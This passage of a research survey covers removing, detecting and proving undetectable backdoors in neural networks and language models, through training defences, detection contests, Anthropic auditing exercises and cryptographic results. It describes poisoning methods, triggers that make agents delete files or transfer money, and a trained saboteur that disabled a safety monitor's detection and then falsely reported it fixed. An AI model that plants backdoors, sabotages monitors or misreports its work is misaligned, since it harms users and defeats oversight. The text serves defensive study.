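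Abad, Franch and colleagues (*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, 2026) looked for inputs other than the original trigger that would still activate a backdoor after a repair. They measured how the original trigger shifts a model's activations on average, then searched for small changes to each picture that would shift them the same way and produce the attacker's label. On models trained to recognise ten classes of photograph, one repair method cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, and another cut it to between 7% and 10%, about chance level. The altered pictures still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time after the first repair and 63% to 85% after the second. Many also worked after a repair that used the real trigger.

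These results are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they first appear, because the altered pictures may be adversarial examples, which also fool clean classifiers. Before any repair, an ordinary search for adversarial examples, which used no information about the backdoor, did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 comparable tests. Abad and colleagues checked that the original trigger did not work on clean models, but that doesn't show how often their search would succeed on those models. Min's team used a similar search, and the changes found by their first version also fooled clean models, so they had to penalise changes that worked on a model without the backdoor.

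### Latent adversarial training

Language models make it harder to search for a trigger, but a defender can imitate the trigger's effect on the activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, do this in two alternating steps. Let $f$ be the part of the model before a chosen layer and $g$ the part after it, so that the model's output for a prompt $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Let $\tilde y$ be a harmful answer, $y$ a harmless one and $L$ the training loss. The first step finds a change $\delta$ to the activations, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

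$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

The second step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that it gives the harmless answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

The defender needs examples of harmful and harmless answers but does not need to know the trigger. If the trigger works by pushing the activations in a similar direction, the model should learn to resist it too.

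The researchers tested this on five models, each with fewer than 10 billion weights. Other researchers had poisoned human feedback so that a trigger switched off the models' refusals. The tests compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, with DPO plus changes to the activations in four layers. A reward model scored the models' answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

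DPO alone did little to remove the backdoors and strengthened one of them. In another model, the average score with the trigger was −12.9 before repair, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent adversarial training. The combination worked least well on a model whose score with the trigger rose from −4.6 to 0.0, well below the 3.9 it got without the trigger. When training also included rough guesses at the trigger, these two models' triggered scores rose to 3.8 and 0.7. Adding latent adversarial training to DPO lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than one percentage point.

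These are average scores, so they don't show how many harmful requests the repaired models still complied with. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they tested it only on five backdoors that switched off refusals, not on any that produced insecure code or a fixed phrase. The method may also suppress behaviour rather than remove it. When the researchers used it to make models forget dangerous knowledge, repeated training on two examples recovered about 60% of the lost test score on average, compared with 75% for models trained without it. They did not report a similar test for backdoors.

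### BEEAR: one shift for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, use the same two steps but look for a single change that works on every prompt. They had noticed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains. For $N$ harmful prompts $x_i$, the first step is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde y_i\big) - L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

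which makes the unwanted answers more likely and the safe ones less likely. The researchers applied the change to the last five tokens of the prompt in the ninth of 32 layers. For the backdoors that turn off refusals, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure". The second step trains the model to answer safely despite the change, and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

The tests covered eight models with 7 billion weights each. For the results in the table, GPT-4 judged whether the answers to harmful requests were fully harmful, and a program checked code for security flaws. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of ten.

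| Backdoor | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, planted by fine-tuning | 5 | 75.8% to 83.3% | 0% to 7.5% | +0.01 to +0.61 |
| Harmful compliance, planted through human feedback | 2 | 91.7% and 95.0% | 0.8% in both | +0.25 and +1.14 |
| Insecure code | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

The gains in helpfulness are relative to models that the attack had already damaged. The original Llama 2 chat model scored 6.37, while the five versions in the first row scored between 4.2 and 5.7 after repair. MT-Bench is also a weak measure of skills such as reasoning.

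BEEAR is much faster than searching for a trigger made of words. In a test on a backdoor with a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, a search for 12-token triggers at the end took almost 21 hours and left an attack success rate of 71.7%. BEEAR took about six minutes and cut the rate to 7.5%.

The result for insecure code is less convincing. Seeing no failures in only 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The defender also used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the dataset the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, though not the same examples. A real defender would have to guess the payload and write their own examples.

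Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the defender's list of unwanted behaviour doesn't cover the attacker's aim. For example, training against harmful compliance might not affect a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. They leave the study of attackers who know the method to future work, but suggest that a trigger with a less uniform effect on the activations might evade it.

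### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that doesn't require guessing the payload. The defender plants their own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes any existing backdoor.

The researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B agents. The triggers came from four families: the user's location, the range of internet addresses they connect from, the language of the request, and a formal writing style. The seven payloads included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always differed from the attacker's in both trigger and payload.

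The defender successfully planted a backdoor in 100 of 115 experiments. Doing so erased the attacker's backdoor in 56 cases, weakened it in 10 and left it working in 15. In the other 19, the model still recognised the attacker's trigger but no longer took the attacker's action. In eight of these, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's harmful action at least half the time, so a defender who stopped at this stage could leave the model with a new danger.

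Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of the backdoors that were left. The attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results. Relatively few of these runs involved backdoors that had survived the first step intact, so the figure is weaker evidence about the backdoors that are hardest to remove. Training the agent simply to complete the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs and lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Training it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action worked in 14 of 18 runs.

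Each step consisted of two passes through its training data. The researchers report success rates only after each step, so the results show that two passes were often enough to stop the behaviour, but not how early it stopped.

Removing one backdoor often removed others. The researchers planted two to four backdoors in the same model and trained away one whose trigger they knew. This cut the success rate of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing an internet-address trigger affected the others least, and in one case a backdoor that transferred money still worked every time. This result fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that different backdoors share internal features. However, for a backdoor planted by weight editing, suppressing any one of those features cut the success rate by at most 42%.

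When the defender knew none of the triggers, several backdoors together were harder to remove than one. Planting a new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 existing backdoors (36%). In a follow-up test, then training the new backdoor away removed 19 of 21.

Two details of the experiment limit how far the results apply. First, the poisoned examples taught the agent to announce that it had recognised a trigger, using the same phrase for every trigger in a family. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase. When attacker and defender used the same family, the original backdoor never survived intact, perhaps because the two shared a phrase. Second, the results depend on how the attacker writes the poisoned examples. When the researchers replanted five surviving backdoors using examples from a different language model, four of them no longer survived.

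Huang and colleagues also examined the internal layers of one repaired agent. It behaved normally when the original trigger was present, but its middle layers still showed signs of detecting the trigger, so the repair may have suppressed the backdoor without fully removing it.

### What a convincing test of removal would include

The language model studies mostly tested repairs with the attacker's exact trigger, although fragments of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. In a better test, evaluators would plant a backdoor that responds to several phrasings, hide all of them from the person repairing the model, and try each one after the repair.

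A thorough test of backdoor removal would retrain the repaired model and a clean one on the same few poisoned examples, as Min's team did. If the repaired model learns the payload much faster, part of the backdoor has survived. Any search for alternative triggers should also be run on a clean model for comparison. The tests should assume an attacker who knows the repair method in advance, as Liu's pruning experiments did. Passing all these tests would make a hidden backdoor much less likely, but only a mathematical proof could cover every possible trigger.

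### Aims that removal studies have covered

Most of these tests involve backdoors that produce outputs the attacker chose, namely wrong labels, compliance with harmful requests, and insecure code. Huang's team also tested agents that take hidden actions, including sending away a user's file. The closest test of sabotage is Liu's traffic-sign attack, which caused arbitrary wrong labels. None of these studies tried to remove a backdoor that makes a language model write gibberish.

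None of them tried to remove a privacy backdoor before the private fine-tuning began either, though some of the methods might work at that stage. Pruning idle units could delete Feng and Tramèr's data traps, which rarely fire, and fine-tuning on similar public data might fill the traps with public records before the private data arrives. A defender could use BEEAR against the backdoor that repeats users' queries, with "repeats its training data" as the unwanted behaviour. All three ideas are untested, and an attacker who expected them could change the backdoor's design.

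Wen and colleagues' tampered models would be harder to repair with BEEAR or latent adversarial training. Both methods need an unwanted answer to train against, and these models produce only unusual errors on records that the defender can't identify.

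## Blind competitions and auditing exercises

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who planted a backdoor also looked for it, and some used their knowledge of it in the search. Kumar picked the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted their scanner's score differently for each payload. In a blind test, a different team searches for the backdoor. The results are stronger evidence because the team must commit to an answer before it learns whether it is right, and its failures usually become public. The organisers still decide how much help to give the team.

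### A working trigger or the planted one

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety ran the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which entrants tried to find the trigger for a known payload. According to Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the organisers took two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, and trained each to produce 100 harmful texts, with ten triggers for each text. Entrants received the weights, all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

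The contest scored two things. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the intended text when it received an entrant's trigger. The other, recall, measured how closely the entrant's triggers matched the planted ones. If the organisers planted triggers $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for a text and $G$ is the set of an entrant's guesses, the recall for that text is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,\max_{g \in G}\, s(p_k, g)$$

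where $s$ is the BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, from 0 to 1. The formula takes the closest guess for each planted trigger. If a team guessed one of the ten exactly and had nothing in common with the other nine, its recall for that text would be 0.1.

The winning entry on the smaller model could make it produce almost any of the harmful texts, scoring 0.987 on that measure, but scored only 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the sample triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts often share a few words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives only the lower figure, but the winner barely beat even that, so the winners had learned next to nothing about the planted triggers.

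The planted triggers were hard to find partly because they were not the strongest ones. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily found other strings that worked better. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, but only partly succeeded. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by a team that reports winning the smaller-model track, describes a trace left by the planting process. A search for one text's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for another text, even when the two had nothing in common.

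A defender who finds a trigger that nobody planted can't use it to block the attacker's trigger. It may not be evidence of an attack either, since a clean model might also respond to some strange string. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a step that checks each candidate, using reworded prompts and small disturbances to separate planted triggers from other strings. The paper describes its results as promising. But real defenders would start with much less information than the contest's entrants, who had the exact payloads and 200 sample triggers.

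### Five hidden jailbreak triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants came much closer to the planted triggers. The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback to plant a different trigger in each of five 7-billion-weight Llama 2 models. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although about 5% had been enough in the original experiments.

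Entrants received the five models, the training questions and answers, and an unpoisoned reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The organisers tested the strings on 2,300 private questions and added up the average scores for the five models. They received 12 valid entries. The table gives the scores of the three prizewinners; lower scores mean more harmful answers. The last column shows how far each entry moved the score from its level with no trigger towards its level with the planted triggers.

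| Triggers | Total score | Share of planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | −37.7 | 100% |
| TML | −33.4 | 91% |
| Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | 84% |
| Cod | −20.4 | 65% |
| None | 12.0 | 0% |

The top two entries compared the models with each other. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. All five models came from the same original, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between them probably belonged to a trigger. For each model, TML kept only the tokens among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the other models. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two candidates can form fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with more than $10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary. TML then changed tokens at random, one at a time,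 and kept any change that made the answers more harmful.

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the second, the comparison had turned up only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had revealed that some triggers were readable English, which helped Mitka guess the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal".

The highest-scoring string was not always the best reconstruction of the planted trigger. On the model whose trigger Mitka found exactly, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. TML found this string by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely.

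Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model with different backdoors. The comparison also works only if training changed the embeddings. Training had not changed them in Khilar's models, so the method would have found nothing. Cod's entry is a better guide to what a defender could do without several versions to compare. It repeatedly altered and combined its best strings to make harmful answers more likely. It did fairly well on four models but had almost no effect on the fifth.

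### TrojAI's 19,264 models

Every model in these two contests had a backdoor, so neither could measure false alarms. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, used both clean and backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that it began in 2020 by testing backdoor detection and later tested removal as well. Research teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on the test models in isolated virtual machines. NIST withheld the models so that people could not solve the problem by hand.

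The organisers built 19,264 models in 27 sets for the programme's rounds and planted backdoors in roughly half of the models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered object detection, text analysis, malware detection, simulated agents and language models with up to 9 billion weights. Only 194 of the models, about 1%, were in the language model rounds. One of those rounds had 12 hidden test models, so a single mistake changed a detector's accuracy by eight percentage points.

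The organisers also made the triggers harder to find. In some image classifiers, the trigger worked only on one class, in one colour or in one part of the picture. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole image, which is a problem for a search for a small patch. In the first language model round, the trigger was easy to find because the model completed the whole phrase when given its first word. For a later payload, the organisers trained a model to answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector couldn't search for a fixed sentence.

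Reese and colleagues divide the main detection methods into two groups, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison. It did much worse on large, complex models, where the backdoor's traces became too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew.

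Weight analysis was also easier when the organisers added backdoors to already trained models, because the weights stayed close to a shared starting point. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tested weight analysis on TrojAI models and presents it as a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the output. But Khilar cites the same paper for the observation that spare capacity in a model may hide a backdoor too well for weight analysis to find. Larger models may have more spare capacity.

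The success of trigger reconstruction may not carry over to today's language models. Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved problem. They describe traditional detection as computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Methods that worked on images also needed substantial changes before they worked on text.

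False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often flagged clean models that made many mistakes or had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The organisers tried to prevent this by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples. Public repositories have no such quality control, so detectors might raise more false alarms there than in the contest.

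### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find out what was wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide its reason for doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

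This is not strictly a backdoor, because no secret trigger separates normal from bad behaviour. Anyone who asks for a recipe may see the effect, though they may not understand it.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of combined work. The fourth could only query the model and failed after more than 70 hours. The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million items of general text they received. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have found the same documents.

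The test may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the secret openly. The teams also varied in size and experience, so their access may not fully explain the difference in results. More evidence of this kind is hard to gather because people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, as *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out. Automated auditors can repeat it, so they could make such tests more reliable.

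Anthropic's next exercise was closer to a backdoor test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work while behaving mostly normally elsewhere, so the trigger was a kind of task instead of a phrase. In one test, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made its detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

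An automated auditor tested these three saboteur models and two benign ones in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher then reviewed the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the guesser knew that three were saboteurs. On its own, the auditor identified only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared in the averages and the overall summary.

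The saboteurs were easier to find because the researchers had not trained them to avoid detection and because the sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The exercise shows that an auditor can set off a backdoor with a broad trigger by testing the right kind of work, but it provides little evidence about whether an auditor could find a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

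### Secret triggers in very large models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest that used secret triggers. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, the firm planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Entrants received the weights and could query the models and read their activations through an online service. They could practise on a smaller model with 7 billion weights.

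Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the firm's results. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English. Jane Street had intended a more precise backdoor, but a general mention of pi often set it off. Only three people found the full trigger and payload of one large model, which was triggered by a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

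These results are hard to turn into a detection rate without knowing how many people tried seriously, and few could run such large models themselves. The contest does show the value of an answer key, because without one an entrant can easily mistake an odd response for the planted payload. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three large models, which doesn't match the firm's count.

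### Aims the contests covered

Most of the planted backdoors produced outputs the attacker had chosen: wrong labels, harmful text, compliance with harmful requests, or advertisements. TrojAI's simulated agents and Anthropic's saboteurs also took harmful actions. Leaving aside the two Jane Street models that nobody fully solved, no backdoor in these contests made a language model write gibberish on demand, and none was meant to reveal private data.

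The closest test of data theft was a 2024 contest at the SaTML conference. Teams built defences to protect a secret in a model's instructions, and other teams tried to extract it using cleverly written messages rather than a planted backdoor.

A blind test of privacy backdoors would need an extra stage, because the stolen records enter the model only when the victim fine-tunes it. Organisers could give some teams a mix of clean and tampered models to inspect, then fine-tune the same models on records that no team had seen. Other teams could then try to recover those records, which would show whether the inspectors had missed a working backdoor.

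## Mathematical results on what can and cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, no practical test can tell a model with a backdoor from one without. This is stronger evidence than a contest in which nobody finds a backdoor, since a better detector might still find it later. Each proof covers only the networks, attackers and defenders that its assumptions describe, and other proofs, with different assumptions, favour the defender.

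### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Both meanings can be explained with a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or with a backdoor, then gives the model to a tester. The tester knows both training procedures but not the attacker's secret, and has to guess which procedure produced the model. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the tester's *advantage* is $2p - 1$, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 if the guess is always right.

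A backdoor is *statistically* undetectable if no tester can gain more than a tiny advantage, even with unlimited computing time. This happens when both procedures produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. Let $P(M)$ and $Q(M)$ be the probabilities that honest and backdoored training produce the model $M$. The total variation distance between them is

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_M |P(M) - Q(M)|$$

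and it equals the largest advantage any tester can have. At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible tester is right only 55% of the time.

A backdoor is *computationally* undetectable if a difference may exist but finding it would take too long. Encryption protects messages in the same way, since an eavesdropper could try every key but would need too much time. Formally, the advantage must shrink towards zero as models grow, for every test whose running time is at most a fixed power of the model's size. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable in this sense assume that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved but many have tried and failed to refute. They also describe what happens as models get larger, so they don't by themselves guarantee anything about a model of a particular size.

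### Hiding a backdoor from queries and from inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it also wants to know whether such a key exists.

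A company can hide a backdoor in any classifier it supplies to a bank if the bank can only query the model. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding even one input on which it differs from the original model is infeasible without the key. Anyone who sees a simpler trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, can copy it, but even someone who has seen many signed inputs can't make a new one.

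*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can read the weights can easily find this backdoor, because the part of the model that checks signatures is visible there. For a bank with white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two much simpler kinds of model. In one, which uses random Fourier features, the input passes through fixed random functions and training adjusts only how the model combines their results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights.

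In both cases, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Even if the bank sees the weights, the training data and those random numbers, distinguishing the model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that experts believe is infeasible. For Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, it is sparse PCA, which involves detecting whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a direction that involves only a few of its many coordinates. Methods like Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures must therefore fail against these backdoors unless they also solve the corresponding problem.

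The proofs also raise a problem for certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example, yet no feasible test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily give the attacker any extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in the Fourier-feature version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

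### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deeper networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must reduce the $n$ input numbers to $m$ numbers, using weights that are drawn at random from a normal distribution and never changed by training. The later layers must not stretch some differences between inputs much more than others, and $\beta$ is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

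The attacker's secret is a change $z$ that they can add to any input while hardly affecting the output. The *strength* of the backdoor measures how much closer together the attacker can bring the outputs for two different inputs than anyone else feasibly can. If other people can get no closer than 0.001 and the attacker always gets within 0.000001, the strength is 1,000. The theorem states that any efficient honest training procedure for such networks has a backdoored version with

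$$d_{\text{TV}} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{strength} \ge \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right)$$

The symbols $\tilde{O}$ and $\tilde{\Omega}$ mean that the formulas omit constants and slowly growing factors. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the distance is roughly 0.1 and the strength is roughly $10^{27}/\beta$.

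Unlimited computing power doesn't help the tester, because honest models almost always have such a $z$ too. A tester who searched for long enough would find one in either kind of model and learn almost nothing from it. The closeness of the two kinds of model therefore doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but the strength does. The attacker knows a $z$ from the start, having generated it together with the random layer, and nobody else can find one in a reasonable time if lattice problems are as hard as assumed.

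Backdooring leaves a faint trace. A tester who sums the squares of all the first-layer weights gets an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the theorem implies that no test of a single model can do much better. A customer could combine the evidence from many models bought from the same dishonest trainer. If the trainer planted a new backdoor in each, this would take, by a rough calculation, on the order of $n/m$ models, or about a hundred in the example above.

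The attacker also has less control than in the loan example, because the secret lets them make two different inputs produce almost the same output but doesn't let them choose that output. In the theorem, $z$ raises or lowers each input number by one, which would hardly be visible in a photograph. The owner would want two such similar photographs to give similar outputs anyway. The researchers scaled $z$ up in their demonstration to make the change to the input larger. They suggest that attackers could use colliding inputs to cause false matches or missed ones, and that an honest developer could use the secret to prove who trained a model.

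The demonstration used small pictures of clothing and a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. In separate tests on a single layer, Bogdanov and colleagues planted far stronger backdoors than the theorem covers. When the layer reduced 100 numbers to 10, the planted change produced an output of size $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. They acknowledge that backdoors this strong are statistically detectable, but think it plausible that no efficient test would find them.

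The conditions also exclude most networks in use. Developers usually train the first layer instead of freezing it. An ordinary classifier also violates the condition on later layers, because it reduces many internal numbers to a few class scores at the end. The demonstration therefore used a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture, and a separate classifier that takes those numbers as input.

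### Attempts to cover modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the single-layer result to networks used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the final layers of a trained image classifier and cover the changes with random noise. Nobody knows the probability distribution of a trained model's weights, so they chose as their baseline the original model with the same kind of noise but no backdoor. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from this baseline is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They also argue that any sound detector must accept the baseline as clean because, under certain conditions, it classifies every input exactly as the original model does.

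Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce this noisy model. This matters because the proof doesn't rule out a detector that looks for the noise itself. Such a detector would also flag harmless models with added noise, but honest publishers have little reason to add it.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they were right about 56% of the time. But clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the proof at these model sizes. If the noise caused the drop, the noisy model doesn't classify every input as the original does. If the backdoor caused it, a tester who knew the original's accuracy could use the drop as evidence of a backdoor.

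Eggen and colleagues attack two modern networks, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, by strengthening a direction in the model's activations that already separates two classes. A trigger then pushes pictures from one class into the other. They conjecture that no practical test would detect this attack, but they have not proved it. The proof for single-layer networks does not apply because it needs a random direction and a known distribution of weights, and this attack has neither. In their conclusion they write of extending a "formal guarantee" to modern networks, but they correctly acknowledge in their list of limitations that they have no such guarantee.

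Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of pictures. It also worked on up to 96% of pictures in models without the backdoor, so in some cases it was mostly an ordinary adversarial example. The backdoor's effect was clearest in one case where the trigger worked on 89% of pictures in the backdoored model and none in the clean one. Clean accuracy usually fell only slightly, though in one case it dropped from 93% to 84%. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, which is unsurprising because they were all source-specific.

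According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors can be planted in a class of neural networks and language models. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. The method is extremely inefficient and far from practical, and the honest models that the backdoored ones are compared with must also contain scrambled programs.

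### Planting a rule through poisoned data means learning it

In all the attacks above, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many of the backdoors researchers have tested came from poisoned data instead, which gives the attacker much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't plant a trigger rule that works like a digital signature.

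A trigger rule decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If the rule is "contains this word", a defender can block the word. But if the rule is a writing style or a sentence structure, the attacker can keep producing new triggers, and the defender needs to know the rule to block them. The danger is a rule that the attacker can easily satisfy but nobody else can work out, however many triggers they see.

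Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker builds a training set $S$ of inputs labelled by this rule, in which triggers come with the payload and other inputs come with normal answers. After training, let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the model $M$ produces the payload on $x$, and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model can then serve as a classifier for the rule:

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

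Anyone who can run the model can tell whether an input triggers the backdoor by checking whether the payload appears. The labelled examples were the training procedure's only information about which inputs are triggers, so if the backdoor works on new inputs, the procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

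The classifier has the same error rates as the backdoor. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and goes off on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of them and activates on 1% of the rest, the classifier is wrong 3% of the time. Keeping the two error rates separate matters when triggers are rare, because a classifier that always answered "not a trigger" would be right almost every time but useless.

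If no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, then poisoning can't plant that rule in a model, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient way to learn it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key in its prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the same argument applies. The proof also covers false comparisons in human feedback, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack, because the attacker can compute them from labelled examples.

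### Testing the argument on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output a fixed hostile phrase when given a trigger. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same original model to detect whether an input was a trigger, using an equal number of labelled examples.

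In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. To apply the easy rule, the attacker checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. To apply the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the total by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 50%.

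| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
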